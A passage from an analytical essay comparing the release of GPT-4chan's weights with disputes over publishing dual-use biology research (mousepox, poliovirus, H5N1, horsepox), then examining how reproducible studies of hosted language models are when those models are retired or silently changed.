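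Kurenkov answered that Kilcher had done much of the work for anyone who wanted a hate speech bot by explaining the method, training the model and linking to code for running it. A programmer with no background in machine learning could not easily have done the training alone. GPT-J can produce abuse, but GPT-4chan did so without being prompted to. Cramer prompted it four times with harmless tweets and got offensive or conspiratorial text three times. A tweet about climate change led to a conspiracy theory about Jews.

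Kilcher conceded that the effect of releasing more information is "never exactly zero" but doubted that it was significant. He had a fair point, because the archive and GPT-J were both public and a competent person could have repeated the training. The release probably made little difference to a skilled propagandist. It would have helped people who could run a model but not train one, and nobody knows how many such people downloaded it. Kurenkov asserted that academics "clearly" did not account for the 1,400 downloads, but a download count doesn't identify who downloaded the model or why.

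This defence doesn't excuse Kilcher's use of the bots, because he is responsible for flooding the board with abuse even if someone else could have done it. It is also hard to reconcile with his claim that the model was valuable for research, since researchers had little need for the weights if a list of swear words could do the same job. He could reply that the model was distinctive enough to study but no more dangerous than such a list, but then he would have to say what researchers could learn from it.

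### Research value and the TruthfulQA result

Kilcher suggested that the model might help people study anonymous political discussion or detect toxic text. For detection, a researcher would compare the probabilities that GPT-4chan and GPT-J assign to the same text. If GPT-4chan assigns a much higher probability, the text resembles the posts on /pol/. Kilcher called his first results promising. This method requires the weights.

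The claim that drew the most attention was Kilcher's statement in his video that fine-tuning on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model". He based this on GPT-4chan doing better than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that Meta later used on Galactica.

Kurenkov objected that all three models scored below chance on the multiple-choice part of the test. On the version with one true answer per question, GPT-4chan got 22.5%, while random guessing would get 22.6%.

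The design of *TruthfulQA* explains how a model can score below chance. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions that some people answer falsely, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They tried many of them on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly. In the multiple-choice part, the tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each listed answer and checks whether the true ones get higher probability. The false answers are popular misconceptions, so a model that has learned the patterns of web text well will often assign them higher probability. Larger models therefore tended to do worse. GPT-J, the 6-billion-weight model Kilcher started from, was 12% less truthful on this part than a related model with 125 million weights.

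A model like that can score higher by forgetting some of what it learned. Kurenkov thought this was the most likely explanation for GPT-4chan's result and predicted that fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings would raise the score even more.

GPT-4chan also did better when it had to write its own answers. But Lin and colleagues counted any answer as truthful if it avoided a false statement, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score. They therefore measured informativeness separately. The best version of GPT-3 was truthful in 58% of its answers, but both truthful and informative in only 21%. An irrelevant insult in reply to a medical question would also count as truthful, because it makes no false claim about medicine. Kurenkov suspected that GPT-4chan had gained from this, and he noted that the program grading the answers had probably not been trained on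 text like GPT-4chan's output.

Results from a later model, frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, fit his explanation of the multiple-choice scores. Its score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell from 56.3% to 48.5% after it was trained on a cleaned version of the same archive. The base model was much better than GPT-J, so its score had more room to fall. The scoring may differ from Kilcher's, so the result is only suggestive, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that training on 4chan posts makes models truthful.

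Kilcher later argued that he had meant to show that the benchmark was flawed. Kurenkov could not find anywhere that Kilcher had presented the result this way, although Mellor reports that Kilcher admitted the benchmark's shortcomings might explain the result. Vee considered the criticism of the benchmark a legitimate contribution to AI research. If so, it was a small one, because Lin and colleagues had already reported that none of their models significantly beat guessing on the multiple-choice part and had explained how an evasive model could score well. Kilcher added a memorable example, and he could have published the scores without the weights.

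Kilcher told Vice that he had posted the model to make his results reproducible. That is a reason to share it with other researchers, but it doesn't explain why he made it public. As Kurenkov pointed out, Kilcher was already asking researchers to contact him for the bots' conversation logs and could have shared the weights the same way.

### Release without deployment

If Kilcher had run the bots but kept the weights to himself, nearly everything in the public statement would still apply, because he would have deceived the same people with the same posts. But the harm would have stopped growing when he switched the bots off. Microsoft was in that position in 2016 with Tay, a Twitter chatbot that users taught to repeat racist remarks. The company took Tay offline in less than 24 hours, according to The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile* (2022).

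If Kilcher had uploaded the weights and never run a bot, the statement would have had no basis. Hugging Face might well have left the model up, since it was at first willing to do so despite knowing about the bots. Oakden-Rayner's objection would have remained. She criticised the experiment, but said in KCramer's thread that her main concern was that anyone could download the model, and she cited the bots as proof of the risk. The bots prove that one person with the weights could fill a tenth of a busy board, but they are poor evidence of how many other people would try, because Kilcher had a video to make and had spent months on the project.

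Deploying a model and releasing it also call for different precautions. Someone who deploys a bot can label it, ask for consent, limit what it posts and stop it when something goes wrong, while someone who releases weights can only choose who gets them and on what terms. frzr-labs, for example, gives Yotsuba's weights only to researchers whose identity it can verify, and its licence forbids them to show the output to anyone who hasn't agreed to see it. frzr-labs relies on the researchers to comply, but it knows who they are.

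Kilcher told The Verge that if he had to criticise himself, it would mostly be for starting the project at all. Most of his critics didn't go that far; they accepted that someone might have good reasons to train such a model. Running the bots was wrong whatever happened to the weights afterwards. Letting anyone download the model is harder to condemn, because the accounts from 2022 don't identify anyone harmed by a downloaded copy. It was still a poor decision, because he gave up control over who got the model when sharing it with researchers on request would have served his stated purpose nearly as well.

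## The disputes over publishing dangerous biology

Kilcher argued that his model didn't let anyone do anything new. Biologists had been having a similar argument since 2001, when journals began publishing a series of papers that critics thought might help someone start an epidemic or poison a population. Journals eventually published all of these papers. An official panel asked them to leave the crucial details out of two bird flu studies, but the attempt failed, partly because nobody could work out how to get those details to the people who needed them.

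### Mousepox

In 2001 Jackson and colleagues reported that a mousepox virus they had genetically modified killed even vaccinated mice. The Australian team had been looking for a way to control plagues of mice. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, which killed about 30% of those it infected before vaccination wiped it out. Critics feared that someone could modify smallpox in the same way and make the vaccine useless.

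*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes the argument that followed. The Australian government thought publication was safer, largely because another team might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous the result could be. Critics replied that knowing how to manipulate smallpox could only endanger society. Other scientists at the same institution said the result had been predictable and that nobody should have attempted the experiment.

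If the result was predictable, that counts against doing the experiment more than against publishing it, because specialists would have learned little from the paper, though other readers might have learned more. Some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone was not enough protection against smallpox, which prompted work on drugs. Nobody is publicly known to have used the result in a weapon. Lewis and colleagues nevertheless hold that disclosure needed a stronger justification here than in most cases, because the worst outcome, a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus, could threaten civilisation.

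### Poliovirus without a sample

The next dispute came less than a year after someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. In 2002 Cello, Paul and Wimmer, of the State University of New York at Stony Brook, reported in *Science* that they had built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and commercially available DNA. The virus paralysed and killed mice. Enemark (2017) writes in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* that the US Defense Department sponsored the three-year project.

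Some critics called the paper scientifically uninteresting, and others called it dangerous. A congressman proposed a resolution criticising *Science* for printing a "blueprint" that might let terrorists cheaply make viruses that infect people. Donald Kennedy, the journal's editor, replied that burying one's head in the sand had never been a fruitful approach to science or public policy, though he agreed that discussion of publication and security should continue.

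Both criticisms could be true. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, a history of the rules on synthetic DNA, points out that scientists had known since the early 1980s that a DNA copy of the poliovirus genome could give rise to live virus. The policy debate changed when scientists showed that nobody needed a live virus to start from. Until then, a government could hope to control a dangerous virus by guarding the samples.

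The word "blueprint" was an exaggeration, however. Vogel, a researcher who interviewed the scientists, found that one of the hardest steps depended on craft skills particular to their laboratory, and that the published protocols did not indicate this. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* uses her work to dispute the idea that people can easily repeat an experiment by reading about it. The missing skills would delay a novice longer than they would delay an experienced virologist, so her finding is more reassuring about amateurs than about a state weapons programme.

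### The milk-supply model

The milk dispute concerned a mathematical model rather than an experiment. Lawrence Wein, a professor of management science at Stanford, and Yifan Liu, a graduate student, modeled a terrorist attack on the American milk supply using botulinum toxin. They estimated that such an attack could kill hundreds of thousands of people, and their paper compared ways to prevent one. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) accepted the paper in 2005, and the US health department asked the journal not to publish it.

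An official at the department warned of "very serious public health and national security consequences", according to HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism*. The objection came late. According to Fox News' *Terrorists May Target Milk Supply*, Wein said he had met with officials and the dairy industry the previous autumn and had sent the paper to a health official who asked for it. He said he took the lack of a reply to mean there was no problem.

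*Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) reports that PNAS held the paper back for about a month while the Academy and the department talked, then published it on 28 June without substantive changes. In an accompanying editorial, the Academy's president, Bruce Alberts, argued that there was everything to be gained by alerting the public and state governments. A spokesman for the department said that it still disagreed, and that if the consequences were dire, the department, not the Academy, would have to deal with them. The complaint was fair, because an editor who misjudges a risk seldom bears the consequences, and the same is true of a company that releases a model.

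The delay gave the Academy time to learn that the industry had improved its pasteurisation since 2001, so the death toll might be lower than the paper estimated. Wein accepted this.

The Federation of American Scientists thought that both Wein and the department had overstated the danger. It called the paper a mathematical model built on "a thin supposition regarding what terrorists can do", because Wein had assumed that they could make enough toxin. This criticism weakens both the case for suppressing the paper and the case for publishing it as a warning, since both depend on terrorists being able to carry out the attack.

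### The 1918 influenza virus

Later in 2005, two papers appeared on the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. One, in *Nature*, completed the virus's genetic sequence. In the other, in *Science*, Tumpey and colleagues reported reconstructing the live virus. The US government had funded the research, and before publication it sent both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), its new advisory panel on dual-use biology. The board recommended publishing them in full.

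An opinion article in the *New York Times* described the genome as "essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction". Kennedy, still the editor of *Science*, thought the risk was far smaller than the benefit of possibly preventing another pandemic.

Paul Keim, a microbiologist who later chaired the board, came to wish it had taken more time. He told *Nature*, in an account republished as Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, that the 1918 papers raised many of the same issues as the bird flu studies six years later. In one respect the issues were sharper for the 1918 virus, because it was already known to spread among people. But it killed about 2.5% of those it infected, while bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections.

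### Two bird flu studies

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people and hardly ever spreads between them. Its true death rate is probably well below the rate among confirmed cases, since mild cases tend to go uncounted, but a version that spread easily could still be catastrophic. In 2006 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made it a priority to find out whether the virus could evolve to spread easily between people. The NIH then funded two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo. A member of the panel recalled that it paid close attention to laboratory safety but that worries about misuse "didn't really surface".

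Both teams produced viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study flu because their infections resemble human ones. Fouchier's virus was a modified H5N1, while Kawaoka's was a hybrid of H5N1 and a milder flu virus.

Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He said that someone had talked him into doing something "really, really stupid", according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Elsewhere he called the product "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", as quoted in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. The public therefore knew that such a virus was possible before any reviewer had decided whether that information should be published.

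### The request to withhold the details

Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. On 12 October the first NSABB members received the manuscripts by courier, with instructions to destroy them after reading. The board spent five and a half weeks on them, exchanging hundreds of emails and holding more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November it recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the methods and the specific mutations, which approved scientists and health officials could obtain separately. The board had never asked for such a restriction.

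The members explained their unanimous decision in *Science* in January 2012, in an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They judged the possible harm to be of "unusually high magnitude" and greater than the benefit of full publication. But they wanted the world to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, so that governments could prepare. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, at first thought redaction was a slippery slope, but changed his mind when he saw how easily others could repeat the work. He said the board had not wanted to "put a recipe out there". Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher on the board, kept reminding people that publication could not be undone.

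The recommendation had no legal force. The US health department endorsed it and passed it to the authors and editors. The editors were unhappy about keeping information from scientists who might need it to protect the public, but both journals said they would comply if someone found a way to give the details to people with a legitimate need.

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers, about 40 in all, announced a 60-day pause on experiments to make dangerous bird flu viruses more transmissible in mammals, and on any experiments with the viruses that already spread between ferrets. The pause, which the NIH said it would also observe, eventually lasted a year. It gave people time to debate the research but did not affect the two results already written up.

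### Why selective sharing failed

WHO brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February. They read the full and the redacted versions of both papers under tight security and concluded that redaction was not viable, given how urgently public health agencies needed the findings. They preferred full publication, after a campaign to explain the research to the public and a review of its safety.

According to their report, someone would have had to decide who qualified for the details, which organisation would control access, how to send the information securely to laboratories around the world, and how to keep it confidential. No such system existed, and the participants did not think anyone could build one quickly. They also noted that the teams had used familiar methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing details.

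Francis Collins, director of the US NIH, told the NSABB that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made a quick system of selective release impossible. Selective release could also endanger a 2011 agreement under which countries share flu viruses in return for some of the benefits. Officials in Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, saw redaction as rich countries keeping useful knowledge for themselves.

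Since 1985, American policy had allowed fundamental research to be either open or classified, with "nothing in between", according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function Research of Concern*. It was hardly practical to classify work that scientists had done in ordinary laboratories and partly described at a conference. Ken Berns, a geneticist on the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for forwarding the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

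Selective sharing worked once, on a small scale. CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reports that the Dutch government allowed a small group of health experts to see Fouchier's details at the Geneva meeting under strict conditions. Controlling a document in one room for two days is far easier than controlling it in surveillance laboratories on several continents for years. No one had tried to build the larger system in advance, although the NSABB had recommended in 2007 that the government develop strategies for communicating sensitive research, including restricted publication. The episode shows that people couldn't improvise such a system in three months with two papers waiting, but it is weaker evidence that they could never build one.

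### The board reverses itself

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. The members read for two hours, heard from the authors and other experts, and received a classified briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

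NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to do serious harm in the near term, because the mutations didn't seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. New evidence about how H5N1 was evolving in the wild had also persuaded them that knowing the mutations might help health agencies watch for dangerous strains. And they worried that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be withholding information that could protect them. But they still held that Fouchier's paper should not include any further information that would let someone build a virus with both properties.

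The six dissenters read the same manuscript and concluded that it was "immediately and directly enabling". They wrote that Fouchier's virus spread between ferrets and appeared to be as dangerous as its parent, which was often deadly in people. They were less concerned about Kawaoka's virus because he had used milder strains. They also doubted the benefits. Wild viruses might evolve differently from the laboratory ones, so looking for the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones. They also thought existing surveillance was unlikely to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

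The disagreement was partly about facts. After the first review, Fouchier and Kawaoka explained that their viruses did not necessarily kill ferrets, which not everyone had understood. David Relman, a microbiologist who voted against publication, saw no new data that made him think Fouchier's virus was any less virulent. Keim said that even the 12 who voted in favour were uneasy about the uncertainty.

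The board was also voting on a different question in March than in November. By March it understood that redaction was not a practical option, which left full publication or none. Keim and several others said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access. The 12 votes therefore show that most members thought publishing Fouchier's paper was better than suppressing it, not that they had come to consider full publication ideal.

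Osterholm, one of the six, complained in a letter that officials had designed the meeting to produce the result it did. CIDRAP News, which is published by the centre Osterholm directed, described the letter in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). He wrote that the experts who advised on how easily others could copy the experiments did similar research themselves, and that nobody who worked on front-line surveillance of H5N1 had spoken. He also revealed that Fouchier already had another worrying result that was not in the manuscript, so the board had only "kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript".

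The NIH rejected the charge, but it had funded both studies, ran the board, and funded some of the board's members. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who favoured publishing both papers, admitted that he had thought about the risk of antagonizing the agency that funded him, though he said he had followed his conscience. The Geneva meeting had a similar weakness, since most of the participants were academic flu researchers. These interests make both groups' support for publication less persuasive than support from people with nothing at stake, though they don't prove that either group was wrong about the risk.

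### The Dutch export licence

The US government accepted the board's advice in April, and *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May. Fouchier's was still held up in the Netherlands. EU rules require a licence to export certain technology with civil and military uses from the EU, and they cover highly pathogenic H5 flu viruses. The Dutch government decided that the rules applied to a manuscript being sent to an American journal. No European government had done so before, and many scientists saw the decision as censorship.

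Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence. "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript," he told *Nature*, as quoted in CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). A ministry spokeswoman said that publishing without a licence could bring up to six years in prison. After officials met scientists and security experts in The Hague, he applied under protest. He received the licence on 27 April, and *Science* published the paper in June.

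Fouchier's hospital took the government to court. EU rules exempt basic research and information already in the public domain, and Fouchier's lawyer claimed both exemptions. In September 2013 a district court rejected both arguments. It held that the paper went beyond known methods, as *Science*'s willingness to publish it suggested, and that making an airborne virus was a practical goal. Fouchier had weakened his case by arguing elsewhere that the work would help with vaccines and surveillance, because research looks less like basic science when a scientist cites its practical benefits to justify publication.

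In 2015 an appeal court annulled the ruling without deciding the main question. The court said Fouchier had suffered no damage that needed a remedy, because he had asked for a licence and got one. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch expert on biosecurity policy, told Arms Control Law that scientists still generally believed they had to apply for a licence. He also pointed out that a paper in a Dutch journal would formally need no licence, although it might reach readers around the world within minutes.

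Enemark's main complaint is that the law gave the government only two choices, to refuse the licence or to allow full publication. The Dutch therefore ended up in the same position as the NSABB, by a different legal route.

No known attack has used either paper. The affair did affect policy, and on the first day of the NSABB's March meeting, the US government issued rules for spotting such research earlier. According to *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015), the argument also moved from terrorism towards laboratory accidents. Accidents are a separate reason for caution about publishing methods, since a well-meaning team might repeat the experiment in a less secure laboratory.

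### Horsepox

In January 2018, Noyce, Lederman and Evans reported in *PLOS ONE* that they had built horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is not a significant threat to people, and nobody had detected it in the wild since the 1980s. But it is closely related to smallpox, whose only known stocks are under guard in Russia and the United States.

*Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (Noyce and Evans, 2018), written by two of the horsepox researchers, acknowledged as a warning that any method for assembling horsepox could also be used to make smallpox. Their virus was the largest anyone had assembled, and they thought it showed that probably no virus was beyond the reach of the technology, so guarding the smallpox stocks was no longer enough.

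Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, objected that the horsepox paper made smallpox technically easier to make and that its purported benefits did not justify this. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, called the concern valid but thought the paper made no major difference to the chance of smallpox returning. Thiel had been the paper's academic editor, so he was partly defending his own decision.

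The benefits were also disputed. Tonix, a pharmaceutical company that helped pay for the work, wanted to turn horsepox into a new smallpox vaccine. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for this weak and the business case even weaker. If he is right, the paper's main benefit was its warning, and the poliovirus paper had already given a version of it in 2002. The horsepox paper extended that warning to the family of viruses that includes smallpox, which made it more relevant both to governments and to anyone who wanted smallpox. Nobody is known to have made smallpox this way since.

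### Ideas, recipes and proofs of possibility

Some of these papers contributed a surprising idea, and others mattered mainly because they proved that something could be done, though critics often described them as recipes. What a journal can achieve by cutting the methods depends on what the paper contributed.

| Case | Main contribution | What would still be public without the methods |
|---|---|---|
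| Mousepox | Idea | A modified poxvirus may defeat a vaccine |
| Poliovirus | Proof | Scientists can build a virus without a live sample |
| Milk supply | Idea | An attack on milk could poison very many people |
| 1918 influenza | Recipe and proof | Scientists can bring back a lost pandemic virus |
| H5N1 | Recipe and proof | Bird flu can become able to spread between mammals |
| Horsepox | Proof, and by some accounts a recipe | Scientists can build a close relative of smallpox |

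A dangerous idea can be conveyed in a sentence. Once a skilled reader knows that a certain kind of change can defeat a vaccine, withholding the laboratory work does little good, so the choice is whether to disclose the idea at all. Warnings can also spread dangerous ideas. Lewis and colleagues give the example of al-Qaeda, which started a biological weapons programme because American officials had expressed such concern about bioterrorism. A public dispute over a paper can have the same effect, because people learn from it which work experts fear most.

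Proof that something can be done matters because most people won't spend years on a project that may be impossible. It helps attackers and defenders alike by removing that doubt, and it remains even when a paper's methods are redacted. The NSABB accepted this with H5N1 and wanted the proof published. It was too late to suppress the proof anyway, because Fouchier had already presented the result in a talk in Malta.

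An editor can withhold something substantial and still publish the finding only when the paper contains a recipe. Fouchier and two colleagues argued that people with bad intentions didn't need their recipe, because the methods were already in print. Enemark replies that a paper also gathers scattered information and explains it clearly, so a reader needs less time and skill. Kurenkov made much the same point about GPT-4chan. It applies more strongly to model weights, because whoever has them doesn't need to follow a recipe.

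How much a recipe helps depends on who reads it. The Geneva participants were probably right that an expert could fill the gaps in a redacted H5N1 paper, but the NSABB member David Franz was worried about "amateurs" and terrorists, who might not be able to. A complete amateur would lack the laboratory skills that Vogel describes and might fail even with the full text. Redaction would therefore have made the most difference to people who could follow the instructions but could not have worked them out themselves. Nobody in the H5N1 dispute could say how many such people there were, or how many of them wanted to cause a pandemic.

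## What others need in order to reproduce a result

Cutting the methods from a paper also keeps them from honest readers, who need them to check the result. Kilcher gave the need to check results as a reason for posting GPT-4chan's weights, and *OPT* states the hope that sharing the model would make research on large language models reproducible. The strength of this reason depends on what a check requires, which differs between AI and biology.

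### Findings, methods, sequences, samples and weights

Model developers can share a finding, the training data and code, or the weights, much as biologists can share a finding, the method behind it, an organism's genetic sequence or a physical sample. These items differ in what a colleague can check with them and in how much work they leave for someone who wants to do harm.

| Item | What a colleague can check with it | What someone still needs to do harm |
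|---|---|---|
| Finding | Whether it fits other results | A method, materials or computing power, and skill |
| Laboratory method | Whether another team gets the same result | Materials, a laboratory and practical skill |
| Gene sequence | How the organism compares with its relatives | Synthetic DNA, a laboratory and the skill to make a live organism |
| Physical sample | How that organism behaves | Equipment and skill to grow and spread it |
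| Training data and code | Whether training gives a similar model | Chips, and engineers who can keep them running |
| Weights | How that model behaves | A computer, plus whatever the particular harm requires |

Biologists can publish a paper without distributing the pathogen it describes. Anyone can read a journal, but samples pass between laboratories, and governments restrict who may hold the most dangerous ones. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues consider lists of named pathogens useful for controlling access to whole organisms, for example through export controls. They prefer to judge a piece of research or an AI model by what it lets people do, such as make a virus spread more easily.

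Synthetic DNA has weakened this separation, as the poliovirus experiment showed. But making a live virus from a sequence still takes a laboratory and practical skill, and DNA suppliers can refuse suspicious orders.

Weights are information, so they can be shared as easily as a paper, but anyone who has them also has the working model. People who want weights published tend to treat them as part of the paper, while those who want them restricted tend to treat them as a sample of the material being studied.

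Model weights are in some ways harder to control than a virus sample. A file can be copied perfectly and sent abroad over the internet, while growing more of a virus takes a laboratory and risks infecting the person doing it.

In other ways, weights are less dangerous than pathogens. A laboratory accident can start an outbreak, but a model does nothing until someone runs it. A chat model produces text, which is all a person needs to harass someone, so for abuse the weights are close to a finished weapon. To start an epidemic, a person with instructions from the model would still need materials, a laboratory and skill. Hacking falls in between, because malicious code needs no laboratory.

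Laboratory work may become less of a barrier. Pannu and colleagues expect AI to let people skip some slow and expensive experiments, and to direct automated laboratories that customers use remotely. By contrast, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect physical testing to stay costly without major investment, so that fields in which a computer can check the answer advance faster. If physical testing does stay costly, it should slow attackers too.

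### The argument from reproducibility

The case for publishing weights so that others can reproduce the work rests on four premises:

1. Science needs independent checks.
2. A check needs the object itself, which here means the weights.
3. The weights have to be public, because sharing them with vetted colleagues is not enough.
4. The value of the check outweighs the harm that the release does.

Reproducing a result in this field can mean training a new model from the same data and code to see whether it turns out similar, or rerunning the same tests on the same weights to see whether the scores hold. Which is appropriate depends on the claim. Kilcher claimed that training on 4chan posts makes a model more truthful, so a proper test would involve training more models. The OPT team's figure for how often OPT-175B gave unsafe replies describes a single model, and checking it requires that model.

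### Why results need checking

For *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 85 papers on language models from two 2024 software engineering conferences. Of the 69 papers that used OpenAI models, 18 seemed to come with complete code and data. Only five of those 18 were complete enough to run, and the team could not fully reproduce any of the five.

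The largest gap was in a study of translating programs between programming languages. The original paper reported that an average of 79.9% of translations from Python succeeded. In 15 repetitions, Angermeir and colleagues never got an average above 56%. The paper did not specify which version of GPT-4 it used, so they had to pick one, and nobody can tell whether the original figure was wrong or the model was different.

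Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that a closed model is good enough for an existence proof, which only has to show that something can happen. For example, one genuine transcript is enough to show that a chatbot can produce working instructions for a weapon.

Reproducing a result in biology can itself be dangerous. To confirm that a modified H5N1 virus spreads between ferrets, a second laboratory would have to make the virus, which creates another chance of an accident. By contrast, a researcher who runs an abusive chat model on a private computer exposes nobody else to it. Biologists may therefore sometimes have good reason to go without an independent check, but AI researchers rarely do.

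### What happens to studies of hosted models

Scientists who study a hosted model depend on the company to keep it running. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a model for writing programs. About a hundred papers had used it, according to AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. After complaints, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to keep Codex available to researchers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* reports.

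A government can also cut off access. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It brought the model back on 1 July with a new safety classifier, which flags more harmless coding requests than the old one. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and an older model answers instead. Anyone who ran the same coding test before the suspension and again after it may therefore have tested two different systems under one name. The commerce secretary reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

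Routine retirements affect many more studies. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) identified the models used in 74,029 papers on language processing. Since 2023, nearly half of these papers have used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of the papers that used such models relied on at least one version that its maker had retired or marked for retirement, and 34.3% relied on at least one that its maker had shut down. For 1,348 papers, none of the closed models they used from the three companies was still available. Only 14% of mentions of closed models gave an exact version, so many papers don't record which version a later researcher would need to request.

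*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found that 42% of the model mentions it counted were of models that their makers had retired by publication or would retire within two years. The median time from publication to retirement was 538 days. Of 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5, 57 came out after Anthropic had retired it, so their readers could never have repeated the work.

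Providers can retire hosted models even faster. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports on a study that finished measuring 15 hosted models on 11 June 2026. By 17 August, ten of them were no longer available.

### When the name stays and the behaviour changes

Companies let users request a dated version of a model. Several researchers have found that the output of such a version can still change, although OpenAI has said that it makes no changes that affect output. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked four models in September 2025 whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in their names, gender and universities. A year later, three of the four were no longer available in the same way. Facchini sent the same 5,400 prompts to the fourth, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and got a different pattern of bias. The advantage for founders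 from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth, and an advantage for French names had disappeared. The results barely changed when Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, which suggests that the change over the year was more than chance.

The evidence is limited because only the pattern as a whole, and no single change, passed the strictest statistical test, and because in 2025 Facchini did not log which model the server reported using. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes a starker case on a smaller scale. An effect that was strong across eight runs on a dated version of GPT-4o in May 2026 was absent from eight identical runs in June. The paper attributes the difference to a silent update, but outsiders can't inspect the server to confirm this.

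A hosted model's behavior can change even when its weights do not. Michaelov and colleagues note that a hosted model usually runs with other software, such as hidden instructions, filters and web search, and that a company can alter any of it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the same version of a hosted model began refusing two questions it had answered two months earlier.

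The OPT team could not reproduce one of GPT-3's published scores through OpenAI's API, and suspected that they had run the test differently from OpenAI. With GPT-3's weights, they could at least have ruled out a change in the model.

When Meta's BlenderBot 3 team ran a safety test of OPT-175B and got a different result from the OPT team's, it could rule out a difference in the weights because both teams had the same ones. Public weights also let researchers keep using a model after a host stops serving it. Partway through the study reported in *ContextEcho* (2026), a company stopped serving a version of DeepSeek-V3, and the researchers ran the same weights through another provider.

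### What a check can do without the weights

Studies fail to reproduce more often because of missing code or data than because of missing weights. In Angermeir and colleagues' sample, 50 of the 85 papers came with no code or data, or with too little to be usable. Of the 18 that looked complete, five had problems with withdrawn models, six with missing files, and six with outdated or unspecified software, and some had more than one of these problems. A field that wants more reproducible results could start by getting authors to upload working code, which for most papers carries no risk of misuse.

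Authors can also publish all of the model's outputs from the experiment. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* recommends treating these outputs as the main record of any study of a hosted model. Readers can use them to check the scoring and the statistics, but not whether the model would produce them again. Kurenkov disputed Kilcher's claim about truthfulness using only the published scores and the design of the test.

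If the claim is about language models in general, testing a different model may be a better check than retesting the same one. In all 16 runs of Facchini's study, every model favoured founders from elite universities, including models that did not exist when the study began. The size of the advantage varied, but newer models reproduced its direction. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) proposes that every study of a closed model also include at least one open model, so that some of the work stays repeatable.

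Some checks do require the weights, but fewer than the argument implies. Researchers need them to check an exact figure for one particular model, or a claim about the calculations inside the model, which a hosted service does not reveal. In principle, a company could make exact figures checkable without releasing weights by keeping an old version running unchanged for years and proving that it had done so, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that offers this.

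### Data and recipe without the weights

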